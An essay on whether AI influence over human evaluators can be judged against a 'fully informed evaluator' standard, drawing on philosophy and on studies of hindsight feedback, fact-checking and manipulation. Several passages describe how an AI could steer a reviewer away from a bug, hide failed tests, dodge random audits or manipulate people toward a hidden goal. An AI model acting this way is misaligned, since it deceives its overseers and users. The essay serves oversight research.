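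The capacity claim, by contrast, affects every large technical evaluation. In a 40-hour week, the reviewer can read 16,000 lines of the program, or 0.8% of it. If one line is faulty and she picks lines at random, she has a 0.8% chance of reading it. Knowing where to look would help her far more than working harder. Doubling her speed would raise her chance only to 1.6%, but a colleague who pointed her to the right file could raise it to nearly 100%.

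This gives an AI system that explains its own work great influence over the evaluator. By telling her which files to read, it can inform her better than months of unaided reading would, or steer her away from a fault in the work without saying anything false. Nobody can tell these cases apart by waiting until she has read everything and asking for her verdict. Some proofs avoid this problem because a computer can check every step, so nobody has to keep the whole proof in mind. The evaluator then has to judge only whether the proved theorem is the one she needed.

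### What would be true under an impossible condition

The informed-evaluator test relies on a claim about what the reviewer would conclude if she knew everything. Philosophers usually assess such claims by imagining situations in which the condition is true but which are otherwise as similar as possible to the actual one, and asking what happens in them. For example, to decide whether she would have noticed a fault if she had read line 40, they imagine that she read it and that everything else was as similar as possible.

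This method fails if the condition cannot hold in any possible situation. On the standard theory, which owes much to David Lewis, every claim with an impossible condition is true, because there is no possible situation in which the condition holds and the conclusion is false. "If she knew everything, she would approve the patch" and "If she knew everything, she would reject it" would both be true. J* would be both 100% and 0%, and the test could pass or fail any influence. Some philosophers have proposed other ways to treat impossible conditions, but they still need to say which impossible situations are relevant.

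If Rosati is right that a fully informed adviser is incoherent, full-information accounts of a person's good have no possible situation to consider. The claim that people lack the capacity to take in all the information leads to a milder problem. No human brain could hold two million lines of code. A larger mind presumably could, so there are possible situations to consider, but there are too many of them.

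In a 1988 discussion of Brandt's account, David Velleman argued that a person could know everything only if her mind were very different, and that many different changes would be enough. These changes might lead her to different conclusions, especially since, as Velleman also argued, people's responses depend on how information is represented to them. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several kinds of idealization that a theorist could use, including access to all the relevant information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, and a long process of argument or negotiation between different perspectives. There is no obvious reason why these should all lead to the same conclusion.

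This doesn't matter much for the patch, because the code determines J* no matter how a theorist imagines expanding the reviewer's mental capacity. The developer's difficulty is finding out what J* is.

The way a theorist enlarges an evaluator's mind matters more for a question of taste. Suppose that, depending on the method, her informed score for an essay could be anywhere from 60 to 80 out of 100. If an AI system moves her score from 30 to 50, she is closer to every number in that range, so the influence passes the test on any version of J*. If it moves her score from 65 to 75, she is closer only if her informed score is above 70, so the test has no definite result. A developer who chose the method after seeing what the AI system had done could make the influence either pass or fail.

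### Frictionless planes and perfect chess

Scientists use conditions that nothing meets all the time. Physics students learn how a block slides down a frictionless plane, although no such plane exists. On a slope of 30 degrees, the block's acceleration is about 4.9 metres per second squared. With friction, it is

*a* = *g*(sin θ − μ cos θ)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, θ is the angle of the slope and μ measures the friction. If μ is 0.05, the acceleration is about 4.5, and if μ is 0.01, it is about 4.8. The idealization is useful because a plane with less friction behaves more like one with none, and because a physicist can calculate how large the difference is.

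A reviewer's judgment may not get steadily closer to the fully informed one as she learns more. Suppose that after 500 hours of reading, she finds that a patch sometimes divides by zero, and decides to reject it. After 1,000 hours, she finds another part of the program that prevents this, and decides to approve the patch. After 3,000 hours, she finds a setting that turns the protection off, and rejects the patch again. Her verdict was worse at 1,000 hours than at 500, even though she had read for twice as long. More reading may well help on average, but a developer would need to test this for each kind of evaluation, since there is no formula for how far a half-informed reviewer's verdict is from a fully informed one.

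Chess is perhaps a better comparison. In a comment on crazy88's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a philosophy student who advises a programmer to make her chess program play "good moves", meaning wise, highly informed moves that won't later turn out to be bad. This doesn't help the programmer, who needs a definition based on the rules, which specify exactly when a player has won. With enough computing power, a program could then work through every continuation and play perfectly. No real computer has that much power, but the definition still gives the programmer something to approximate.

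Yudkowsky thinks ideal-adviser theories are appealing for a similar reason. They seem to describe a procedure that a computer could approximate by giving a model of a person more accurate knowledge and letting it reason for longer. The comparison with chess is fairly good for the patch, because a crash shows that a verdict was wrong much as checkmate shows that a game is lost. Nothing comparable shows that a choice between lives was wrong. Each life the informed self adds to her memories may also change how she judges the others, so she could live a thousand more without getting closer to a final answer.

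## Using informed judgment as evidence

Many people who work on AI hope to use informed judgment as evidence of what is good or correct, even if it can't serve as the definition. Someone who knows their watch runs five minutes fast can still use it to catch a train. Similarly, these people can accept most of the objections to informed judgment as a definition and ask only whether an estimate of J* gives them useful information. That depends on who makes the estimate and what kinds of error it contains.

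Muehlhauser and Williamson took this position in the published version of crazy88's post, which is about Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the proposal with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, since he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

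The full proposal extends this to everybody. The AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and it would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. A later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes a case in which the extrapolation shows that nearly everyone wants protection from a machine that would make them into paperclips, but that people still disagree about pizza toppings. The system should then provide the protection and not interfere with people's choice of toppings.

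Working out what humanity would want probably requires, at least in part, working out what individuals would want, so the proposal seems to face Sobel's objections to full-information accounts. Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that the AI system needs only a reasonably accurate way to find out what is good for someone, and that some methods avoid most of Sobel's objections.

### A parliament of informed selves

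Their example is a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It works as follows:

1. The AI system simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths.
2. It appoints some of these versions to a parliament.
3. The members vote on the choices she faces and trade with one another. For example, a member who cares mainly about music might give up her say over where to live in return for more say over working hours.
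4. The system treats the result as evidence of what is good for the person.

The parliament addresses Sobel's worry about too many voices because it has a rule for combining them. It also avoids the two objections to his amnesia model, because no member lives more than one life, so nobody has to forget a life and then suddenly remember it.

If Sobel is right that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, no member can compare her own life with all the others. Choosing the members is also difficult. If most of the lives open to someone would drive her insane, a random selection could lead to what Muehlhauser and Williamson call "a vote by the mad". And a simulation accurate enough to be useful might be someone with moral claims.

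Muehlhauser and Williamson think the missing experience could invalidate a definition of a person's good but might be tolerable in a method for estimating it. They say they would consider themselves better informed about their values if they knew what their own parliaments had decided. That seems right, since a woman who learned that most versions of herself had voted against a career in law would have a reason to reconsider, even if she went on to study law.

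The rules of bargaining can ruin the estimate, though. Arbital includes a note from 2023 in which Yudkowsky accepts a criticism by Thomas Cederborg of Bostrom's original design. In that design, if the members fail to agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. Suppose that 1% of the members want to make everyone else miserable, and that this would be 100 times as bad for the others as a friendly dictator would be good. The expected value of failing to agree is then

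0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

for each of the others. They would do slightly better by getting nothing at all, so the spiteful 1% can demand everything. Cederborg's criticism is about a parliament of different people. In a parliament of one person's possible selves, the spiteful member could be a version who has come to despise the life she started from.

Sobel objects that such a member, an informed self, might look down on the actual self's life and think her better off dead. The parliament deals with this objection less well than with his others. In comments on the post, Yudkowsky tries to meet it by changing how the adviser evaluates lives. His basic procedure, which he also used for the glass of bleach, reruns the person's decision with the AI system's better picture of the world.

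Yudkowsky thinks the contemptuous adviser has a fault that the system would have to correct anyway. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position, and a loss typically hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Experimenters can exploit this to make people's preferences circular. A consistent model of someone's values therefore has to evaluate outcomes directly, rather than as gains or losses. Such a model would no longer treat an ordinary life as a terrible fall from its own level. It also contains an accurate model of the actual person, so it can predict how much she would enjoy a modest improvement.

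He also doubts that the right judgment of a life is the one a person would make after living it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, and he doesn't want an AI system to count this as a reason to give him some. He would prefer it to judge each life by his current values, given accurate knowledge of what the life is like. This makes the amnesia unnecessary, but it relies heavily on the values someone happens to start with. The tactless woman might discover through empathy that she had been missing something, and Yudkowsky's procedure would need a way to tell her discovery from an addiction.

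### Which errors survive

The conditional fallacy still applies when informed judgment is treated as evidence, but it then biases the evidence rather than refuting the standard. An informed reviewer still never recommends an extra check, because she already knows what it would find.

Asking additional informed reviewers wouldn't help, because they would all make the same mistake. A developer who understands the bias can get around it by asking the informed reviewer only whether each patch is safe. Suppose she says that 30 of 100 patches with inconclusive test results contain a serious fault, and suppose an hour-long check of a patch would reveal any such fault. He can then work out that checking all 100 patches would take 100 hours and catch 30 serious faults, and decide whether that is worth the time.

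The identity objection has little force on factual matters, such as whether a patch will crash. On questions of value, it still matters how far the informed self has moved from the actual one, and Yudkowsky suggests a rough way to gauge this. He calls an extrapolation short-distance if the person would readily agree with it once somebody explained it, medium-distance if she would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and long-distance if she would find it incomprehensible. He also uses "spread" for how unpredictable the extrapolated answer is, and "muddle" for how much it contradicts itself.

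Yudkowsky would let our distant future selves veto things much more readily than recommend them. If they would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, he thinks this may be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have. Reviewers could follow a similar rule. If they estimate that the informed reviewer would be horrified by a release, that is a good reason to delay it, even if nobody can yet explain why. An estimate that she would approve, for reasons the actual reviewer can't follow, is a much weaker reason to go ahead.

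The rule isn't neutral, because delay can also do harm. If the patch closes a security hole, holding it back leaves users exposed, and the developer has to weigh the veto against that risk.

### Passing tests and a hidden bug

Partial information often doesn't lead towards the answer that full information would support, at least for a while. This gives more weight to the objection that nobody could take in all the information. Suppose that 400 out of 1,000 similar patches are safe. The tests pass for 392 of the safe patches and for 168 of the faulty ones, whose bugs are in parts of the program that the tests don't reach. A reviewer who knows only these figures should start out 40% confident that a patch is safe. If the tests pass, her confidence should rise to 392 out of 560, or 70%. If she then finds a bug that corrupts users' files, it should fall to nearly 0%.

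J* is 0% for this patch, so the passing tests moved her further from it, even though they were accurate and she reasoned from them correctly. She came close to J* only when she learned of the bug.

Across all 1,000 patches, the tests help. They move her in the wrong direction for 176 patches (the 168 faulty ones that pass and the 8 safe ones that fail) and in the right direction for the other 824. If we count a safe patch as 1 and a faulty one as 0, her average squared error falls from 0.24 to about 0.13. In general, someone who reasons well from new evidence, and allows for how it reached her, can expect her squared error to fall or stay the same, although any particular piece of evidence may mislead her.

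When a developer compares two ways of informing reviewers across many patches, they can use partial information in place of full information. But partial information is a poor guide to whether a single explanation was acceptable. It is also unreliable when an AI system chooses what the reviewer sees, because the system can leave out a bug it has found.

Real code reviews produce similar reversals. *SWE-Gate* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write software, describes a proposed change to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. The first version did what its author wanted, but a reviewer pointed out that it altered a public interface in a way that would break other people's programs, and recommended adding a parameter instead. A change like this can pass every test of the new feature and still be unacceptable, so the benchmark tests the feature and the reviewers' requirements separately.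 Someone who has seen only the feature test results has more information than someone who has seen no results, but may be more confident in the wrong verdict.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Another way to get closer to an informed judgment is to wait until the outcome of the advice is known. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on AI shopping assistants. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and the chatbot learns to give more of the kinds they rate highly. People usually give these ratings straight after the conversation, so they have to guess how well the advice will turn out.

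Liang and colleagues use "foresight value" to mean the value a user expects at the end of the conversation. It depends on her beliefs, which the chatbot has just influenced. The hindsight value depends instead on what a separate model of the world predicts will happen once she acts.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot falsely tells her that a certain set has it. In the study, a purchase that meets the customer's requirement at the lowest available price is worth 1, and one that fails the requirement is worth −1. If she becomes 95% sure that the set has 8K resolution, her foresight value for buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the world model gives the set only a 10% chance of having 8K resolution, the hindsight value is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. A more convincing lie can raise the foresight value but not the hindsight value, because the world model has no access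 to the conversation.

The method therefore removes the chatbot's incentive to create false expectations, even if the simulated outcomes are sometimes wrong. The simulation's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot can't increase them by misleading her. It could still learn to steer customers towards products that the simulation overrates.

The researchers generated conversations in which a customer had a requirement and three options, and only the chatbot could see all the features. A larger language model played the customer and judged which of two conversations was more satisfactory, either immediately or after a simulated outcome. In one set of runs, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average true value of its customers' choices was −0.71. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback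 received a lower rating, 0.41, but the true value was higher, at 0.18.

They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model, with 200 people recruited online. Half used the version trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used the version trained on hindsight. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

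| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants received almost the same immediate ratings, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the better one. For the version trained on immediate feedback, the researchers found no significant correlation between how satisfied users were at first and how well they had chosen. Those users' first impressions were therefore almost useless for predicting the outcome.

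This is good evidence that a modest amount of extra information can greatly improve a judgment. But the participants were far from fully informed. Buyers learned only whether one checkable requirement had been met, and non-buyers learned nothing new. The hindsight rating is therefore a limited baseline, and a system can learn to exploit whatever the rating leaves out.

Liang and colleagues report a case where this happened. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models had them, one at $950 and the other at $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight told her that only the $950 one did, and she bought it. Its racks adjusted, so she would have been content in hindsight, and she would not have learned from the outcome that she could have saved $180.

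The researchers also prove that looking further ahead brings a judgment closer to one based on the whole outcome. If the rewards at each step stay within a fixed range *r* and shrink in importance by a factor γ per step, then stopping after *N* steps changes the comparison between two systems by at most

γᴺ⁺¹*r* / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and *r* at 1, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and less than 0.05 after 50. Partial information approximates full information here because the calculation gives late consequences little weight. That weighting poorly suits a patch that works for four years and then deletes everyone's records.

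### Evaluators with more evidence, time or knowledge

For factual questions, researchers can compare ordinary evaluators with better ones directly. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. High-quality raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and these labels served as a practical substitute for J*. Ordinary participants working without help agreed with the labels 75.1% of the time.

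The researchers then showed different groups different parts of an AI fact-checker's work, and focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence. Unaided participants judged 69.3% of these correctly, compared with 73.3% for participants who saw only the fact-checker's search results and quoted evidence. Seeing this material raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's verdict was right, and did not detectably lower it when the verdict was wrong.

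Showing people the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict as well had a bigger effect in both directions. Their accuracy rose to 86% when the verdict was right but fell significantly below that of unaided participants when it was wrong. An argument can move an evaluator a long way towards J* in one case and away from it in the next, and the evaluator can be just as confident both times. A developer who looked only at the cases where the AI system was right would conclude that the more persuasive presentation was better.

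The results also changed as people gained experience. In a later round, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing the full reasoning with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate. So even if a developer shows that a kind of explanation informs people now, they can't assume it always will. The labels can also be wrong, because careful raters can share a common mistake, for instance when most websites repeat the same false claim.

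Time is another extra resource. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources better than people in a hurry. But among those with enough time, people who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, while people without access to one scored 44.3%. The difference was modest and the researchers urge caution about it, but it is a reason not to assume that an evaluator with more tools is closer to her informed self.

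Outside the laboratory, there is usually no known correct answer to compare people's conclusions with. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate their chatbot conversations immediately and again when a later email suggested that they might have acted on the advice. They collected 71 pairs of ratings, about 44 hours apart on average. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what a chatbot said, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

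Trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly, and only just (p = 0.045). With five independent tests, at least one p-value that low would appear by chance more than a fifth of the time. The follow-up questions may also have made people more critical, as one participant reported. So the study shows that later judgments can differ from first impressions and gives some examples of why, but it can't show how much closer the later judgments are to J*.

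Some people never find out that they were wrong. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent messages the assistant had written for them and later regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me". Others adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that the assistant had endorsed. A follow-up survey would pick up the regret, but someone who still believes the theory may give the assistant the top rating.

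Political scientists estimate informed opinion in a different way, by comparing people who know a lot about politics with similar people who know little. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels used such comparisons to estimate how Americans would have voted in presidential elections if they had all been well informed. He estimated that being well informed would have changed a person's chance of supporting a candidate by about ten percentage points on average.

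Developers could use the same method to predict how an evaluator's ratings would change if she had an expert's knowledge. But the method compares different people, and those who follow politics closely may differ from their neighbours in ways that age, income and education don't capture. People also counted as "well informed" only because an interviewer had rated them at the top of a scale. A developer can use such an estimate to learn what people like her tend to conclude when they know more. This is useful if he cares about averages, but much less useful if he wants to know whether one explanation misled one reviewer.

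### Who makes the estimate

All these methods need someone to decide what counts as better informed. For the hardest evaluations, the obvious candidate is the AI system itself, because it may understand the patch better than anyone else. But it may also be the system whose influence the developer is trying to judge.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes a way to get such estimates in *implementing our considered judgment*. He defines his considered judgment on a question as the answer he would give after a few days' work, with access to an oracle that supplied his considered judgment on any other question he asked. A machine would predict these answers and rely on its predictions 99% of the time. Christiano would work out the other 1% himself, so that the machine could learn from his answers.

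A machine that perfectly predicts a person's considered judgment can give that judgment on any question. Christiano points out that a machine could be very accurate on average and still be useless. Nearly all possible questions are meaningless strings of characters, so a machine trained on random ones could be right 99.999% of the time and wrong about every question anyone would want to ask. He proposes training the machine on the kinds of questions it will have to answer.

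Rare faults cause similar trouble even with the right questions. Suppose an AI system estimates J* for 10,000 patches a year, and people thoroughly check a random 1% of them. If the system is wrong about ten patches with hidden bugs, the chance that none of the ten is in the sample is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the system would probably pass its audit with a perfect record. It would be even more likely to pass if it could predict which patches people would check, so the selection has to be unpredictable to the system, as Christiano's scheme also requires.

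A system can also influence the answers it is supposed to predict. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) considered an agent that learns its values by asking people questions. If the agent preferred some answers to others, it could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, use ambiguous words or ask leading questions. An AI system that wanted its patches approved could use the same methods when asking what a reviewer "would think if she understood", and every answer it recorded would still be genuine.

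Liang and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging. When they simulated outcomes with the chatbot's own underlying model instead of the larger one, the true value of customers' choices was 0.12, slightly below the larger model's 0.18 and far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. A system can apparently help to judge itself if the simulation doesn't include what it told the customer. But these models were small, and nothing suggests that they were trying to influence their own evaluation. A more capable system might recognise that it was simulating the results of its own advice and make them look good, even without seeing the conversation.

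Yudkowsky was wary of such estimates even between people. He wrote that a person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering in each other's lives. In his example, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is decisive, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky thought that different precautions would apply to AI systems, which might extrapolate much better than people. That is a reason to use them as estimators only once there is independent evidence that they are accurate and honest. An AI system's own estimate of J* can't provide that evidence.

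Developers can at least choose the method of estimation before they know which explanations will pass. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can agree on how to measure it, which is easier before they see the result. It also warns against repeatedly revising a method until its answers look acceptable, because the version that passes is likely to be the first one whose remaining flaws are all hidden. The same could happen to a developer who keeps adjusting an AI system's estimates of J* until the reviewers stop objecting, especially if the system is also giving them reasons to stop.

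## Tests of persuasion that do without a fully informed self

A developer who can't get a trustworthy estimate of J* might prefer a test that doesn't need one. He could look at the methods an AI system uses to persuade people, ask whether an evaluator would object to those methods if she knew about them, or compare the evaluator with the person she would have been without the system. Most of these tests replace the fully informed self with another imaginary person, and some of the same objections apply to that person.

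### Judging the means

A process test judges persuasion by the methods a system uses, regardless of the result. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* because they thought existing safeguards concentrated on the results of persuasion. They define rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They define manipulation as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage how people make decisions.

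A process test does well on the patch with the hidden fault, where the informed-evaluator test got both verdicts wrong. It approves the honest explanation, which reports the test results correctly, and rejects the lie about an invented bug, which misrepresents the code.

The conditional fallacy has little force against this kind of test. If the system tells the reviewer not to bother with another check, the developer asks whether it gave her good reasons, not what someone who already knew the result would do. He also doesn't need to imagine a transformed reviewer whose authority the actual one could question, or a mind that could hold two million lines of code.

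Developers can also apply the test before releasing a model, by reading its answers. El-Sayed and colleagues think this precaution is necessary because chatbots adjust to each reply, can persuade people in steps too small to notice, and hold far more conversations than anyone could review.

Good methods can still lead to bad results. El-Sayed and colleagues mention someone who hears good arguments for giving a child a nutritious meal but has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. This persuasion passes a process test, and it would also pass a test that uses a limited baseline.

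It is also hard to say which methods are bad. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since a fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and shame a client about his body in the same conversation. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that researchers still disagreed about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

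Philosophers haven't settled the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes accounts that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure. The trickery accounts cover Iago's lies to Othello but seem to miss a teenager who nags his parents for a phone, while the pressure accounts have the opposite problem. Some philosophers conclude that no definition will cover every case.

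This disagreement affects cases like the reviewer who becomes more cautious after seeing interviews about a severe outage. On one version of the trickery account, an emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation. The interviews are then manipulative if they make her more afraid than a 2% risk of an outage warrants, and someone has to decide how much fear is warranted. If the answer is "as much as she would feel if she understood the decision properly", the test depends on the informed self again. A process test avoids the three objections most easily when the fault is a plain falsehood, such as an invented bug or a made-up deadline.

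Omissions are another difficulty, since a system can hide a failed test without saying anything false. The developer can count this as misrepresentation only if there is a rule about which facts the system must report. For code, the rule can require the system to report every failed test, but it is much harder to list the facts it must include in advice about whether to change careers.

### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

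Researchers at Google DeepMind have since applied the process approach. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, using topics from public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of information cards, and the rest talked to the model for at least five turns. The model always had a hidden goal, such as getting people to oppose a policy or put more money into a risky fund. The researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics in half of these conversations, and not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone in the other half. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition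 or giving up part of their bonus.

The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows whether talking to the model changed people's minds more than reading slanted material did. It can't show how far anyone ended up from a balanced view.

The researchers measured the process by counting replies that contained at least one of eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They did this only for public policy, where 30.3% of replies contained a tactic when the model was told to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. Yet in that domain they found no significant difference between the two versions of the model in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Both versions changed beliefs more often than the cards did.

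In finance, the version with instructions to manipulate did better on one of four measures, which was strengthening beliefs that people already leaned towards. In health, it reversed people's opinions more often than the other version or the cards, while the version without those instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen an existing belief. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it disparaged some group. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

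Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates doesn't reliably predict how well the manipulation works. A developer therefore can't use a test of the model's methods as an easier substitute for a test of its effects. If retraining cut a model's rate of manipulative replies from 30.3% to 8.8%, the model might still change just as many minds.

He might still have good reason to retrain it. Many ethicists think manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, and on that view the 30.3% rate is bad whether or not anyone's beliefs changed. Even the lower rate of 8.8% is fairly high. If each reply independently had that chance of containing a tactic, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one.

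The study also doesn't show that the less manipulative version persuaded people honestly. That version argued for one side while hiding its goal, and the study's list of tactics didn't include leaving out inconvenient facts. A change of mind doesn't show that anyone was misled, either. The funds and supplements were fictional and the policies were disputed, so there was no correct answer to check people's final opinions against.

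Where correct answers exist, developers can measure mistakes directly. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment with 108 people in which an AI system trying to cause errors raised the error rate by 40 percentage points in half an hour. The scenarios involved 40,000-word documents, so the task was closer to an evaluator's work than a conversation about petitions is. For something like a software patch, a developer could measure the reviewers' errors and the system's tactics, and act if either got worse.

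### Whether she would object if she knew

Several philosophers think manipulation has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Alan Strudler's suggestion that an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of it. This suggests a disclosure test, in which we consider how someone would respond if she learned how a system had influenced her.

The encyclopedia's example of a surgeon shows the test at its best. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of people survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who worries about this can give both figures and explain that the wording affects people's choices. If the patient still wants the operation, her choice doesn't depend on the wording, and nobody has to work out what she would want if she knew all of medicine.

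The test still relies on a counterfactual, but it adds only a little information. The standard is what the patient would conclude if she also knew how the surgeon's words affect her, not what she would conclude if she knew everything. She could easily take in this extra fact, and learning it would hardly make her a different person. But telling her can change her response for reasons unrelated to whether the influence was acceptable, which is a small version of the conditional fallacy.

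Suppose an AI system corrects a reviewer's misreading of a test, which raises her confidence in a patch from 40% to 60%. The system predicts that she will follow her colleagues, so it then mentions that they have all approved the patch, and her confidence rises to 70%. When the developer tells her why the system mentioned them, she is so annoyed that she distrusts everything it said, and her confidence drops to 45%. It looks as though 25 of the 30 points she gained depended on her not knowing the system's reason, although the remark about her colleagues added only 10.

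The developer could get a better answer by giving some reviewers the explanation without the remark. If they average 60% and the others average 70%, the remark added 10 points, and he has learned this without provoking anyone.

The answer can also depend on when he asks. If he asks the reviewer beforehand, she may object to any attempt to change her mind, including one that would correct a serious mistake. If he asks afterwards, the influence may have shaped her answer. For example, someone who has become a conspiracy theorist might be grateful to learn that a system chose his videos to convert him.

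Openness isn't enough to make influence acceptable, either. Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are usually obvious to the person subjected to them. If a system openly pressures a tired reviewer by asking "Are you sure?" twenty times, she may give in while still objecting to it. The developer therefore has to ask whether she would object to the influence, as well as whether it would still work if it were disclosed.

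Shemmer requires the informed self to assume that the actual self knows what the recommendation is. This requirement works partly like a disclosure test, and it rules out the invented bug for a similar reason.

Real disclosures are often less effective than imagined ones because people may not notice or use them. Bengio and colleagues report that labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation. Readers learn from such a label where the content came from, but not how it is meant to influence them, so a more specific disclosure might work better.

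### The European Union's ban

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some forms of manipulation, and the ban combines several of these tests. In the 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote, it applies only when all of the following hold:

- An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision.
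- As a result, the person takes a decision that she "would not have otherwise taken".
- The decision causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to her or to others.

The final text keeps these conditions with minor changes of wording. They cover the method, the person's ability to decide, what would have happened otherwise, and the result. The ban doesn't depend on J*, because "informed" here requires less than full information. A patient can make an informed decision about an operation without knowing everything her surgeon knows.

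Because every condition has to hold, the ban doesn't cover a good deal of bad influence. The reviewer who hears about the invented bug was 40% confident in the patch and would have rejected it anyway, so the lie doesn't change her decision. If a system exaggerates the test results and raises another reviewer's confidence from 70% to 99%, she may stop watching for faults after the release, but the exaggeration didn't cause her to approve the patch, since she would have approved it at 70%. A shopper who buys the wrong television because of a chatbot's false claim has probably not suffered significant harm.

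These gaps are easier to defend in a law that prohibits products than in a developer's own standards. Akbulut and colleagues looked for smaller effects than the Act requires, partly because researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, and partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. But the Act does count harm to third parties, so it could apply if a system deceived a reviewer and this harmed callers to an emergency line.

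### Comparing with life without the AI

Applying the Act's third condition requires working out what a person would otherwise have decided. A developer can estimate this for a single decision by withholding the system's explanation from a random half of reviewers. The comparison is harder when a system changes what people want over months or years, because it may also change how they judge the system.

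Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most models of AI decision-making use one fixed reward function, which scores each action the system could take. In theirs, a person is always in some cognitive state θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The system's actions can change her state. She can use her present reward function to score actions that the system would take while she was in a different state.

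Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist or remains one. If it does nothing, he goes back to his original views. The original Bob gives the system 10 points for each round in which it does nothing and −100 for each round in which it shows him conspiracy theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 for doing nothing and 100 for showing them. Over ten rounds, the totals are:

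| | By the original Bob's standards | By the conspiracy theorist's standards | By Bob's standards at each moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show them | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always show them | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

No policy is best by both of Bob's standards, so a developer has to decide which ones count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding and find problems with all of them.

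A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if there are more than two rounds, since one bad round leads to many good ones. They think recommender systems that learn from clicks do something similar. A system that uses only his final opinion would convert him even if there were just one round. The hindsight ratings in the RLHS study avoided this problem because whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on what its owner believes.

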